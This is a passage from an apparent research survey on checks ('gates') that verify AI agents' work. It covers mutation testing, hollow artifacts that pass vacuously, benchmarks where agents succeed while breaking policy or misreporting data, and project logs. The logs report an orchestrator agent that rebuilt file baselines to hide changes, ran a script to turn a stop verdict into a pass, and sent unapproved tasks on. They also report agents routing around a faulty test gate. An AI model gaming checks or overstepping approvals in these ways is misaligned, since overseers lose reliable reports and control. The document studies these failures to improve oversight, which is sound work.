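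### From 47 defects to none

The damage tests found 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| The gate accepted damaged work | 20 |
| The gate still accepted damaged work after a partial repair | 14 |
| The gate refused sound work | 2 |
| The gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 defects as vacuous gates, which pass when the thing they should check is absent. This can't be right for the last two rows, where the gate didn't pass anything it should have blocked. The 34 defects in the first two rows are false accepts, and some of them may belong to the same gate at different stages of repair.

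The test program also had defects. At first it could run only one type of gate, so 24 tasks produced no verdict and were missing from every count. After that repair, 84 of 233 edited items came back as "could not run" and dropped out of the calculation, including every result for seven tasks. The false-accept rate looked perfect because many of the difficult cases were not counted. This accidental omission had much the same effect as discarding the faults a gate misses. Reports of a false-accept rate should therefore include the number of items that received no verdict.

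Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates and reran the tests. The last row of the table comes from a later test with a new kind of damage.

| Damage | Tasks | Damaged items that passed | 95% upper bound | Sound items refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical edits, after repair | 57 | 0 of 171 | 2.2% | 0 of 62 |
| Models' edits, after repair | 10 | 0 of 38 | 9.2% | Not tested |
| New edits, gates frozen | 54 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 35.4% | 0 of 35 |

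The first two rows together contain 209 damaged items and no false accepts. When none of *n* items passes, the upper bound on the false-accept rate is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), which is 1.8% for 209 items.

That bound isn't meaningful, because the 209 items weren't a random sample of the defects that matter and the researchers had repaired the gates in response to these same tests. A rate of zero shows that the gates no longer fail on these items, but it doesn't show how they would handle others.

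The test set was also less varied than its size suggests. The 171 mechanically damaged items come from applying three edits to each of 57 tasks, and all three edits destroy the whole content of a file. A gate that detects a missing document will usually catch all three. If each task counted once, the result would be 0 of 57, with an upper bound of 6.3%, but this figure would still come from gates that had already been repaired against the test.

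### Hollow artifacts

To find out what the repaired gates still missed, Bhardwaj and colleagues froze them and tested them on hollow artifacts, which were edited to keep the required structure but lose their content. Examples include a data file with its required fields left empty, a document with headings but no text beneath them, and a program whose functions no longer did anything. The researchers recorded the results before making any further repairs.

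In the first count, 21 of 67 hollow items passed. The researchers compared these 21 with the stated requirements and decided that seven were not defective. One task, for instance, required that a set of tests contain no fixed waiting times. Removing the contents of the tests also removed the waiting times, so the hollow version met the requirement. Excluding those seven, 14 of 60 items passed (23.3%, 95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%).

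This correction partly breaks the researchers' own rule, because they reviewed only the items the gates had passed. Some of the 46 refused items may have been sound too. If so, they should not be in the denominator, and the true false-accept rate is higher than 23.3%. The effect is probably small, because the gates refused none of the 35 items the researchers had labelled sound in advance.

Excluding two of the seven items is more debatable, because they had passed a schema gate. A schema is a formal description of the fields a file must have. The researchers treated any file that fits the schema as correct, so by their definition a schema gate can never accept bad work. If those two items count as defective, the rate is 16 of 62, or 26%.

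Eleven of the 14 false accepts were vacuous passes that the earlier edits could not have produced. For example, one gate required every dataset to have an approved licence, and it passed after the edit emptied the list of datasets. The earlier edits had destroyed the whole file, which the gate detected.

The other three were a privacy policy, a confidentiality agreement and an agreement on handling personal data, all with headings but no text under them. Bhardwaj and colleagues had already found this defect by hand in a gate for operating instructions and changed that gate to require text under each heading, but they had not changed three other gates with the same design. The earlier edits couldn't reveal this omission because they removed the headings along with the text.

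The three gates were repaired after the measurement, so the 23.3% false-accept rate describes them before the repair. It also applies only to hollow artifacts. The same frozen gates had a rate of zero against the old kind of damage, and neither rate holds for damage in general. A designer who measures a rate of zero learns more from testing a new kind of damage than from adding items with the old kind.

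### A hollow report on the checkout failure

The same thing can happen to the seven gate lines for the invented checkout failure. Start with a correct report that blames the configuration change at 14:02. Suppose that every entry also has a short explanation, such as what a log line shows or how a cause would produce the errors. The task was to explain the failure, so a report without any explanations is defective, whatever the gates decide. Three damaged versions give these results:

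| Damaged version | Result |
|---|---|
| The file is empty | E1 refuses it because it has fewer than five evidence entries |
| The field names remain but every list is empty | E1 refuses it for the same reason |
| The identifiers, cause names and test results remain, but every explanation is blank | It passes all seven lines |

The third version names "configuration change" as the cause, marks it as supported and cites a real record. It doesn't mention the connection limit or explain why a lower limit would make requests time out, though an engineer could perhaps work this out from the record. This version passes because none of the seven lines checks the explanations.

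The designer could require at least 15 words of explanation in the conclusion. The gates would then refuse all three versions, and the measured false-accept rate would fall from one in three to zero. But the report would pass again if its explanation read, "We reviewed all the evidence in detail, and it confirms that the stated cause explains the failure fully." That sentence has 18 words and could follow any diagnosis, right or wrong.

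### Gates that see only what the model declares

A hollow report passes because the gates don't detect missing content. The gates in *VERITYGATE* check only the facts that the model lists, so content that is present can also go unchecked.

The test case is a program that picks the best combination of credit cards for a household. A language model then explains the choice in a series of claims. For each claim it writes a sentence, gives the claim a type, and lists the records, names and numbers behind it. The four gates check that:

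- every listed record exists in the program's output
- every listed name is on the list of permitted names
- every listed number exactly matches a permitted number
- the claim cites the kind of record that its type requires, such as a record of the winning card for a comparison between cards

The benchmark combines 50 spending profiles, three goals and three models, which gives 450 cases. In each case the model writes one explanation with the full evidence and one with only a short summary, so there are 900 explanations. The researcher collected a set without repairs and another in which the model could revise its claims once after seeing the gates' errors. With the full evidence, the results were:

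| Model | Claims that passed, without → with repair | Passing claims per explanation, without → with repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

For Llama and Sonnet, repair slightly raised the pass rate but reduced the number of passing claims that reached the user. A model can also raise its pass rate by making fewer claims. Without repair, GPT-4o-mini had a higher pass rate with the summary (26.1%) than with the full evidence (19.7%), but produced fewer passing claims per explanation (1.29 versus 1.60).

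A rejected claim may still be true. After repair, at least 97% of each model's rejected claims broke the rule that a claim must cite a particular type of record. In a smaller follow-up, 138 of 139 such claims did cite a record, but of the wrong type. Three human raters checked 25 claims and unanimously accepted four rejected ones. The gates had rejected those four mainly over formatting, because they treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers.

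The raters also unanimously rejected one claim that had passed the gates. Its sentence mentioned "general purchases", which was not a permitted name, but the model had declared no records, names or numbers, so the gates had nothing to check. If the model omits a list, the program substitutes an empty one, which passes because it contains no invalid items. Most claim types still require at least one record, but two do not, so a model could assign either of those types to a sentence, cite nothing, and pass all four gates whatever the sentence said.

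*VERITYGATE* measures how often the gates reject what models write, but it has no set of claims with known defects, so it can't give a false-accept rate. The design implies, though, that a claim would pass every time if a tester changed a number in the sentence and left the declared list alone.

### From planted damage to real mistakes

A damage test measures a gate's false-accept rate, which is the share of planted defects that the gate passes. How often defective work gets through in real use also depends on how often the agent produces it. Suppose a gate passes 23% of hollow reports. If an agent writes a hollow report in one run out of 1,000, the gate will pass a hollow report about once in every 4,300 runs. If the agent writes one in every ten runs, the gate will pass about 23 in every 1,000 runs.

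In ordinary software, tests that detect more planted faults also tend to detect more real ones, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). It is less clear whether this holds for gates on agents' work. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark that plants faults in recorded agent runs, matches each fault to a documented kind of agent failure. This makes the faults plausible but doesn't establish how common they are. The benchmark also doesn't show whether its damaged runs otherwise resemble undamaged ones. If they don't, a detector could score well by spotting signs of the editing.

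The choice of what to damage also limits what a test can find. Bhardwaj and colleagues edited only the agents' files, so their tests could not expose self-attestation, a fault in the code that reads a value supplied by the party being checked. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, instead damaged the workflow definitions, including the rules on which tools each agent may use. They made 1,084 damaged versions of ten workflows. The baseline test suites were worst at detecting removed restrictions, catching only 19% to 28% of them. This may be because an agent can still finish its task with one fewer restriction, so a test that checks only the outcome will pass.

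For gates on reasoning, the most important gap in these tests is work that is detailed but wrong. The catalogue's tasks mostly require a file that meets stated rules, such as accounts that balance, and the edits that gave the 23.3% figure remove content. In the checkout example, Run A's diagnosis is detailed but names the wrong service. Testing for errors like that would require replacing the cause in correct diagnoses with a plausible wrong one, backed by a real but irrelevant log entry, and counting how many pass.

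The rates also come from gates that the researchers wrote, for tasks they chose. The hardware project applied the same method to other gates but used different faults, so its 48% detection rate can't be compared directly with the 23.3% false-accept rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues have released their test program and say the rates apply only to their own gates, so other designers would have to run the program on theirs.

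## How often a complete procedure and a correct answer come apart

Damage tests count the planted faults that a gate misses, but they don't measure how often an agent's ordinary runs skip the procedure and still succeed, or follow it and still fail. To measure this, researchers score each run separately for procedure and outcome. Most of this work studies successes reached improperly, and much less of it studies runs that follow the procedure and fail.

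### Correct outcomes reached improperly

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, rescored agents on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ²-bench. The benchmark gives credit for the right result, however the agent reached it. A "corrupt success" is a run that earns this credit but fails at least one of six checks:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
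- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It had carried out the actions it claimed.
- The data it reported matched what its tools had returned.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

GPT-5 judged all six. The table gives the results over four attempts at each task.

| Agent and domain | Successes | Successes that passed all six checks | Corrupt share of successes |
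|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Many of these violations involved false information rather than skipped steps. In the airline runs, false statements about the policy made up 47.8% of Kimi's violations. Mistral's largest group, at 28.4%, was misreported data, such as wrong refund amounts and invented flight details. A gate that only checks whether the agent opened a booking before changing it would pass all of these runs, so the corrupt share doesn't measure how many runs a typical stage gate would reject.

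Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Some false alarms came from wording, such as when the judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. They didn't check the cleared runs in the same way, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have biased the results in its favour.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap in regulated customer service in *CXBENCH*. They ran seven models on 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other fields. In one banking task, a customer disputes a transaction orally, and the agent must tell them that the bank requires written confirmation and give the address for the letter. An agent that omits this notice can still file the same dispute as one that gives it.

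One program checks the final business records. The process verdict comes from a second program, which checks, for example, the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a model judge, which works through a checklist of requirements that depend on meaning. A run must satisfy both to pass on process.

Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right outcome, but only 116 of those also passed on process. The other 466, or 80% of the successful runs, broke at least one rule. For one of the agents, gpt-5.4, the published rates are detailed enough to fill in all four combinations:

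| | Right outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Process passed | 25 | 1 |
| Process failed | 52 | 42 |

The deterministic rules caught 137 of the 466 improper successes. Only the model judge flagged the other 329. If those flags were correct, a gate using only the deterministic rules would have passed 71% of the improper successes.

A software engineer who labelled 120 runs by one of the agents agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failure verdicts but only 23 of its 33 passes. This suggests that the count of 116 fully successful runs is, if anything, too high. Yu and colleagues had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

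The size of the gap also depends on how strict the rules are. In 47 of the improper successes, the agent broke a rule to read a summary of the insurance policy before checking whether the person reporting a claim is authorized to do so. That order comes from a company workflow, not the cited regulations. Without this rule, one model's fully successful runs would rise from 18 to 24 out of 120. Some of the 466 runs may therefore resemble run B in the checkout example, which skipped a formality but still found the true cause.

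### A procedure written as logic

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write procedures in a language based on linear temporal logic, a formal logic for the order of events. One of their rules is

G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point in the trace", the arrow means "if … then", and F means "now or at some later point". So whenever the agent searches, it must later cite something. A trace of two searches followed by a citation satisfies the rule. A trace with a search, a citation and then another search breaks it, because no citation follows the last search.

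Because the rule is precise, its gaps are easy to see. A trace with no searches satisfies it trivially, so another rule has to require a search. One citation at the end satisfies it for any number of searches, even if the citation is unrelated to all of them. As with Ray's rule about payment confirmations, a program can't enforce this rule until the agent tries to finish.

Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

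C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all the rules)

A score of 0.9 therefore means that the agent broke something, and a gate that required every rule would refuse the run.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 artificial procedures. The prompt tells the agent which arithmetic tools to call, in what order and under what conditions, and the answer is a whole number. They ran each model 360 times in each of three setups. In the first, the program does not intervene. In the second, it blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. In the third, it blocks such calls and ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

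| Model | Compliance, no intervention | Compliance, warning | Correct, no intervention | Correct, warning | Correct, run can be ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
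| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |

Without intervention, compliance was a poor guide to which model would answer correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of the answers right but satisfied only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the rules much more closely but got fewer than half of the answers right. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often send several calls at once when the procedure requires them in sequence. On arithmetic tasks, this shortcut may not harm the answer.

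Warnings raised compliance for five models but lowered accuracy for five of the seven tested. Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4-26B showed both effects. Average accuracy still rose by two points because DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 23 points and Gemma-4-31B gained 40. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that warnings help most models on both measures, but their detailed results contradict this for accuracy. When the program could end the run, accuracy fell for all seven models, and the average dropped from 65% to 52%.

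There is no settled explanation for when enforcement helps. One possibility is that repeated interruptions by the program disrupt a model that already reaches the right answer in its own way. Warnings lowered the scores of the two most accurate models, which had the furthest to fall, by 15 and 23 points.

Training on the rules worked better than enforcing them. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that was half compliance, a quarter correctness and a quarter similarity to a reference trace. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. Because the reward also included correctness and no comparison model was trained on correctness alone, the accuracy gain can't be attributed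 entirely to rewarding compliance.

In one case, training made both scores worse. On seven small tasks with nested loops, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 14.3% and compliance from 0.956 to 0.560. According to Elkoussy and Perez, the untrained model had produced very short traces that satisfied the rules without running the inner loop. Its high compliance score was therefore close to a vacuous pass. After training, the model attempted the whole procedure and failed.

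### Correct answers without the required reasons

Rules about tool calls don't cover the reasons an agent gives for its conclusion. *RGDT-BENCH* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines these reasons in tasks where a model applies written rules to a case, such as a contract or a set of basketball transactions. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim, so a check of the answer alone would treat them as equal. The first cites a missed deadline but overlooks a valid waiver of that deadline. The second recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it.

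To score a response, one language model extracts the claims from its written reasoning without seeing the reference solution. A program then compares the claims with that solution. The response counts as complete only if it:

1. applies the required rules
2. judges every required condition correctly
3. supports those judgements with evidence from the case
4. combines them in the prescribed way
5. reaches the correct decision

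This is far more demanding than an ordinary stage gate. An ordinary gate can count the conditions an agent has judged, but here the program can also check each judgment against a reference answer.

Zhao and colleagues collected 86,784 responses from six models. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers lacked complete support. The share ranged from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The average falls only to 35.7% if responses don't have to state the final step of combining the judgements, which some may have done without writing it down. More than a third of the incomplete responses failed in at least two of the four areas of reasoning.

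The program's labels probably overstate how many correct answers have incomplete support. Human reviewers checked 360 responses and agreed with 84.2% of the labels. They agreed with 92.7% of the "complete" labels, but the program gave that label to only 78.5% of the responses they considered complete. If these rates held among correct answers, the true share with incomplete support would be about 29%. This estimate is rough because the reviewers drew their sample from preset groups and included wrong answers.

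Incomplete support is also hard to detect without the reference solution. Zhao and colleagues used 17 existing evaluators, including model judges, to score correct answers, and measured how often each evaluator scored a complete response higher than an incomplete one. The best did so 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model they trained on their own labels reached 69.2%.

Human raters found similar omissions in reasoning about code. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 programming tasks. Twenty-one people rated the reasoning for efficiency, logical consistency and completeness, with three raters for each task. Incompleteness was the most common type of problem, at 44.5%, and most often the models failed to consider edge cases, which are unusual inputs that a program must handle.

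Incomplete reasoning was only weakly associated with failure. The rank correlation between the completeness rating and failure was −0.219 on hard tasks and −0.096 on the others, where −1 would mean less complete reasoning always went with more failure. Only 14 tasks in the sample were hard, so the difference between the two figures is uncertain. A gate that forced a model to list edge cases would address the most common omission, but these correlations give little reason to expect much more working code.

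### Complete procedures with wrong answers

Run A, in which the agent completes every stage but blames the wrong service, is the more worrying case for a gate because nothing stops it. Researchers measure this case less often than improper success. Cao and colleagues report how many successful runs pass their six checks, but not how many failed runs do. Zhao and colleagues use a definition that excludes the case, since a response with the wrong decision can't count as complete.

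In Yu and colleagues' results for gpt-5.4, only one of 120 runs passed on process but failed on outcome. This isn't good evidence that such runs are rare, because an agent that never files the customer's request also misses steps that the process rules require, and so tends to fail both checks.

One of the arithmetic procedures gives a clearer example. Gemma-4-26B averaged 96.5% compliance on it but gave the right answer only 6.7% of the time. The procedure requires the agent to call a tool for every number in a list, call a second tool for some of the results, and add everything up. The agent does the addition itself, so the rules about tool calls would not detect a mistake in the sum. Elkoussy and Perez don't say that such mistakes caused the wrong answers.

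Their second experiment covers all four combinations of a complete or incomplete procedure and a right or wrong answer. They asked three models to find where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public software projects. The models could list folders and open files. An answer counted as grounded if every identifier in it, including file paths and function names, appeared in a file the model had opened. The default prompt told the model to read the code and not rely on memory, and a stricter prompt told it to refuse if it hadn't read the answer.

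| Model and prompt | Correct, grounded | Wrong, grounded | Correct, ungrounded | Wrong, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, default | 3.4% | 48.4% | 7.5% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 4.1% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, default | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, strict | 0.3% | 3.4% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, default | 0.0% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, strict | 3.4% | 9.7% | 44.7% | 42.2% |

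About half of the runs with the smallest model were grounded and wrong. Typically, the agent opened a file and named it in the answer, but the function was in another file. Under the default prompt, 7% of this model's grounded answers were correct, compared with 16% of its ungrounded ones. A gate that let through only grounded answers would therefore have lowered the share of correct answers.

The two larger models had the opposite problem. They answered about half of the questions correctly under the default prompt, but none of their correct answers was fully grounded. With the strict prompt, Qwen3.5-397B opened about seven more files per run and its accuracy rose by ten points. The number of grounded answers barely changed, and 91.7% of the grounded answers were refusals. A refusal passes the check automatically because it contains no file names or identifiers to verify.

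An answer can be marked "ungrounded" even if the agent didn't answer from memory. A path that the agent saw in a folder listing doesn't count unless it also opened the file, and one unsupported name is enough to fail a long answer. In one ungrounded run, the agent opened several files, and 53 of the 76 names in its answer appeared in them. The grader also marked this answer wrong because the agent named the file with the main definition of the class, while the answer key listed a version in a folder of examples. That verdict is debatable, and other questions with several possible locations could have the same problem.

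Elkoussy and Perez also used a model to judge whether the trace supported each answer. The model accepted 6.4% of the answers, while the grounding rule accepted 20.9%. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of the runs, mainly because both rejected most answers. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. How many runs fall in each cell of the table therefore depends heavily on which method is used to judge support.

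### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A gate checks what the agent wrote and did, but the agent may have reached its answer another way. Stated reasoning is faithful if it reports the considerations that led the model to its conclusion. In the checkout example, an agent might recognise a familiar pattern of timeouts and immediately settle on the connection limit. It could then list two more causes and run a query for each because the gates require it. The trace would look the same if the agent had based its answer on the query results.

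Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect when an agent reaches a correct output through flawed inference. They propose adding the agent's reasoning to the trace, but this helps only if the reasoning is faithful to how the agent reached its output. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the support a model states from the factors that caused its answer, and their completeness labels describe only the stated support.

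The questions about software projects provide some indirect evidence. In one run under the default prompt, the agent listed three folders of the plotting library matplotlib, opened no files and named the wrong file as the location of a function. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the answer to the model's memory of how the library is organised. The run failed the grounding rule because the agent had read nothing. If the agent had opened the file it named, the same answer would have passed, even if the model had already chosen it from memory. READ-GATE has the same limit, since it can show that an agent read a passage but not that the answer came from it.

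To test the role of written steps more directly, Xue and colleagues took tasks that a model had solved and made it reason in fewer steps. Cutting the number of steps by 10% to 30% often left the success rate unchanged on standard tasks but reduced it considerably on hard ones. This suggests that some written steps were unnecessary on standard tasks and that more of them mattered on hard tasks. But a model can also fit the same reasoning into fewer, longer steps, so the result doesn't show which steps influenced the answer.

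Another difficulty is that the raters assessed an account of the reasoning that the models wrote in a requested format. Xue and colleagues asked every model to present its reasoning in numbered steps, because raw reasoning is long and hard to rate. This included DeepSeek-R1, which produces a separate record of its reasoning. Most stage gates have the same problem, since they check a file that the agent prepared for inspection.

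A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. For the checkout failure, a tester could rerun the agent on a copy of the records in which the connection limit stayed at 100 and the matching timeouts were absent. If the agent still blamed the limit, it could not have based its diagnosis on the evidence it cited. A gate can't make this comparison from a single trace.

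## Records from projects that used gates

Researchers can rarely rerun an agent on altered evidence in a working project, but the project's logs show problems they don't plant, such as gates that malfunction or users who change their minds halfway through a task.

IACDM, Moreira's method for developing software with an agent, has eight phases. The agent identifies the problem and designs the software. It then criticises and simplifies its design until it stops changing, writes the code, tests it and reviews the lessons. A program outside the model checks 39 exit criteria during the process.

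### Criteria marked as met

In the critique phase, the agent examines every module of the design from up to 19 angles, such as security and hidden assumptions, and must enter its findings in a table called the coverage matrix. In the first implementations, where the agent set every criterion itself, this table was almost always missing, even though the agents always marked the criterion as met. The criterion never required the table's file to exist, so the agents hadn't evaded the gate.

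Moreira analysed 27 recovered project records from this period but later withdrew all the figures. The software had changed repeatedly while the records accumulated, and some of its faults could have affected them. One could argue that some figures were unaffected, but there was no independent record to check this against. The early projects therefore show that the criteria could fail to reflect the work, but they provide no reliable rates.

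### A witness that missed passing tests

Moreira then ran twelve new projects with one fixed version of the software and an analysis plan registered in advance. The projects were small, with 8 to 12 modules each and a median duration of 3.3 hours. The study mainly tested whether the 19 angles of criticism find different defects, so its evidence about gates is a by-product. Moreira excluded seven other projects, mostly because repairs to the software would have mixed different versions. Two of the seven were excluded because the agent did not follow an instruction that no gate enforced.

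By this time the testing phase had its witness criterion for passing tests. In 4 of the 12 projects, the program that watches the test runner failed to register tests that had passed. Moreira identified three causes:

- The program searched the output for certain words, and one test tool printed them in a different order.
- A repeated setting suppressed the summary line that the program needed.
- The output was readable, but the program never ran. Moreira could not establish why.

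The false refusal could also become permanent. Once the program had recorded a failure, it kept that failure if it couldn't read a later run, so rerunning the passing tests didn't clear it. All four agents got past the gate by giving the program output from a real test run, and all disclosed this without being asked. No agent falsified a result, but the program accepted any input in the right format and kept no record of its origin, so an invented result would also have passed.

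The twelve projects produced 390 criteria records, averaging 791 characters, and none was empty. In the four affected projects, the record correctly showed that the tests had passed but omitted the mechanism's failure. An auditor who read only these records would conclude that the gate had worked in all twelve projects. The agents' narrative logs contained the missing information.

Moreira concludes that making a gate harder to forge, without also fixing its false refusals, produces "stuck agents rather than honest ones". An agent that has finished the work but has no legitimate way to pass the gate can only stop or go around it. The workarounds did no harm here because the tests had passed, but routine workarounds make it harder to spot one that hides unfinished work. Six of the fourteen repairs that Moreira specified after these projects concern this gate. They are meant to be made together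 so that a stricter gate does not block more finished work.

### What the gates let through

IACDM makes the agent write down its assumptions and its solutions to critical design faults, but no later gate checked whether the finished program matched them. Moreira found four violations across the twelve projects. In one, the program was supposed to process its input piece by piece, but its memory use grew in proportion to the input. In another, the design depended on only one thread running at a time, but the underlying framework used several. All four violations were discovered by chance, for example through a timer in an unrelated test.

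A human check can also be a formality. Moreira, the operator, ran and judged the finished program in eight projects. In three others, Moreira judged results that the agent had produced. In the remaining project, Moreira approved the program without running it, and four defects surfaced later, including the memory growth. That approval showed only that a person had agreed, much as a self-marked criterion shows only that an agent has set a value. One project isn't enough to tell how many of the defects a proper trial would have caught.

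### When a gate becomes advice

Moreira published versions of IACDM for several coding agents, including GitHub Copilot. At the time, Copilot had no way to run a separate program that watches the agent, so Moreira estimated that most of the enforcement had no effect. The phases, criteria and prompts were the same as in the other versions, but nothing outside the model could check its statements that criteria were met and phases complete. Moreira withdrew the Copilot version in May 2026.

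A version for models that run on the user's own computer had the same limitation but stayed available. The program that controls its phases could no longer observe events the agent didn't report, but it could still block the agent from moving to the next phase. This suggests that being able to block the agent matters more than being able to observe it.

The Copilot withdrawal is a single case. Moreira did not run the two versions on the same tasks or measure how much of the enforcement had stopped working. Moreira also designed the method, operated the twelve projects and assessed the results. All twelve projects used the same generating model, and Moreira ran none without the method. The records are still good evidence that particular faults occurred, and Moreira had little reason to exaggerate them.

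### Nine features under a workflow of instructions

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined a system in which almost every control is advisory. They designed it for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it on nine pieces of work, which they call features, in seven projects. Five of the nine delivered books, a research dossier or a research paper instead of software. The work passes through six stages:

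1. a record of the decision to be carried out
2. a specification
3. a plan
4. a list of tasks
5. execution
6. archiving

The user approves each document before the next stage begins, and a second instance of the model reviews it against a fixed list of defects. During execution, a main agent called the orchestrator gives each task to a new executor agent, which may change only the files named in its task. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the files in the project folder with a list made at the start of the round. If a file not named in any task has changed, the orchestrator should stop, but it is itself a model, so nothing forces it to.

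The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks. Five features finished, two were interrupted, and two were still in progress, so not all of the remaining tasks failed. The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of the 247 block checks in the logs.

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks that reported it | Rounds stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud synchronisation software | 6 | 3 |
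| Changes by the orchestrator outside any task, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| Files rebuilt by a test command | 1 | 0 |
| A syntax check that the executor ran on its own initiative | 1 | 1 |

Synchronisation software caused three of the four stops. The fourth concerned temporary files that the executor had left behind, and the authors approved deleting them. The check therefore stopped the agents only once for something they had done without authorisation, and it was minor. The executor may have behaved well, or the check may have missed things. Without a comparison, there is no way to tell how much the controls prevented.

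Abdo and Brom read every entry and found undeclared changes that the check had missed and the orchestrator had recorded as clean. In one project, the orchestrator had deleted synchronisation files without asking and had rerun parts of a data-processing program outside any task. At least three times, it made a new starting list that already included such changes, so later checks could not detect them. Abdo and Brom did not count these cases, because it was often debatable whether a change they had authorised was undeclared. Nobody can repeat the checks, because the orchestrator saved file lists only for whole rounds.

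Once, the orchestrator recorded that a round had to stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the original verdict remained, but the work continued. This broke the rules and looks like tampering. However, the authors had ordered the undeclared change that led to the stop, so the orchestrator may have been trying to correct what it took for a false alarm.

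This stop resulted from a misunderstanding about the figures in a book chapter. The orchestrator asked whether to keep the original figures or replace them, and took an ambiguous reply as permission to replace them. It added four tasks to a list the authors had already approved. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited them and sent them to the executor without consulting the authors or the reviewer again. When the authors saw the result, they ordered the original figures restored. The file check flagged this authorised reversal but probably missed the unauthorised replacement, because the added tasks presumably declared the files they changed.

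Abdo and Brom recovered 111 of the reviewer's reports on 20 documents. For 15 of the 20, the first review contained at least one finding serious enough to block the document. The most frequent findings were technical claims without proof, subjective acceptance criteria and tests that could not run as written. Nobody checked whether the findings were right. The reviewer was also less independent than intended, because the orchestrator had added its own comments to 39 of the 81 recorded requests, including claims that it had fixed earlier problems.

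Recording a problem did not always get it fixed. In four tasks of the same round, the executor noted that a chapter's text never referred to two of its figures. The orchestrator copied the note into the log each time, but nobody acted on it until the authors read the chapter.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users, and counted writing their own paper as one of the nine features. Claude Code did much of the analysis, using logs it had written itself. Abdo and Brom suggest moving the file check and the power to stop into ordinary software, but have not tested this.

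### A 99.5% pass rate

In the spec-driven workflow, the orchestrator recorded 236 of 247 checks (96%) as clean, but this is little evidence of how much of the work was right. Nguyen and Tran state that the acceptance rate in their own system is likewise not a rate of task success. In that system, a verifier decides whether to accept an agent's claim that a task is complete. The verifier accepted the claim in 1,791 of the 1,800 verifications with a known outcome (99.5%).

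The figure covers only verifications that took place, and Nguyen and Tran could not calculate what share of all tasks reached the verifier. A task can also appear more than once, for instance if the verifier blocks it and then accepts it after a repair. Acceptance means that the claim met the system's own conditions, which nobody compared with an independent judgement of the work.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks and claims to have completed 600. The verifier accepts 597 of these claims (99.5%), but only 450 of the accepted results are right, so the agent has succeeded on 45% of its tasks. The verification log would look the same if all 597 results were right.

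The sample is also narrow. One source produced 1,762 of the 1,801 entries, most of the data are synthetic, and only 17 entries come from production use. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of how the gate would perform elsewhere.

Nguyen and Tran also ran a second checker in the background, where it couldn't affect the outcome. By their count, only 2 of the 518 cases it marked for blocking should have been blocked. They kept it advisory. Enforcing its verdicts would have caused the kind of false refusals that Moreira's agents had to work around.

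### Reports that claim more than the work achieved

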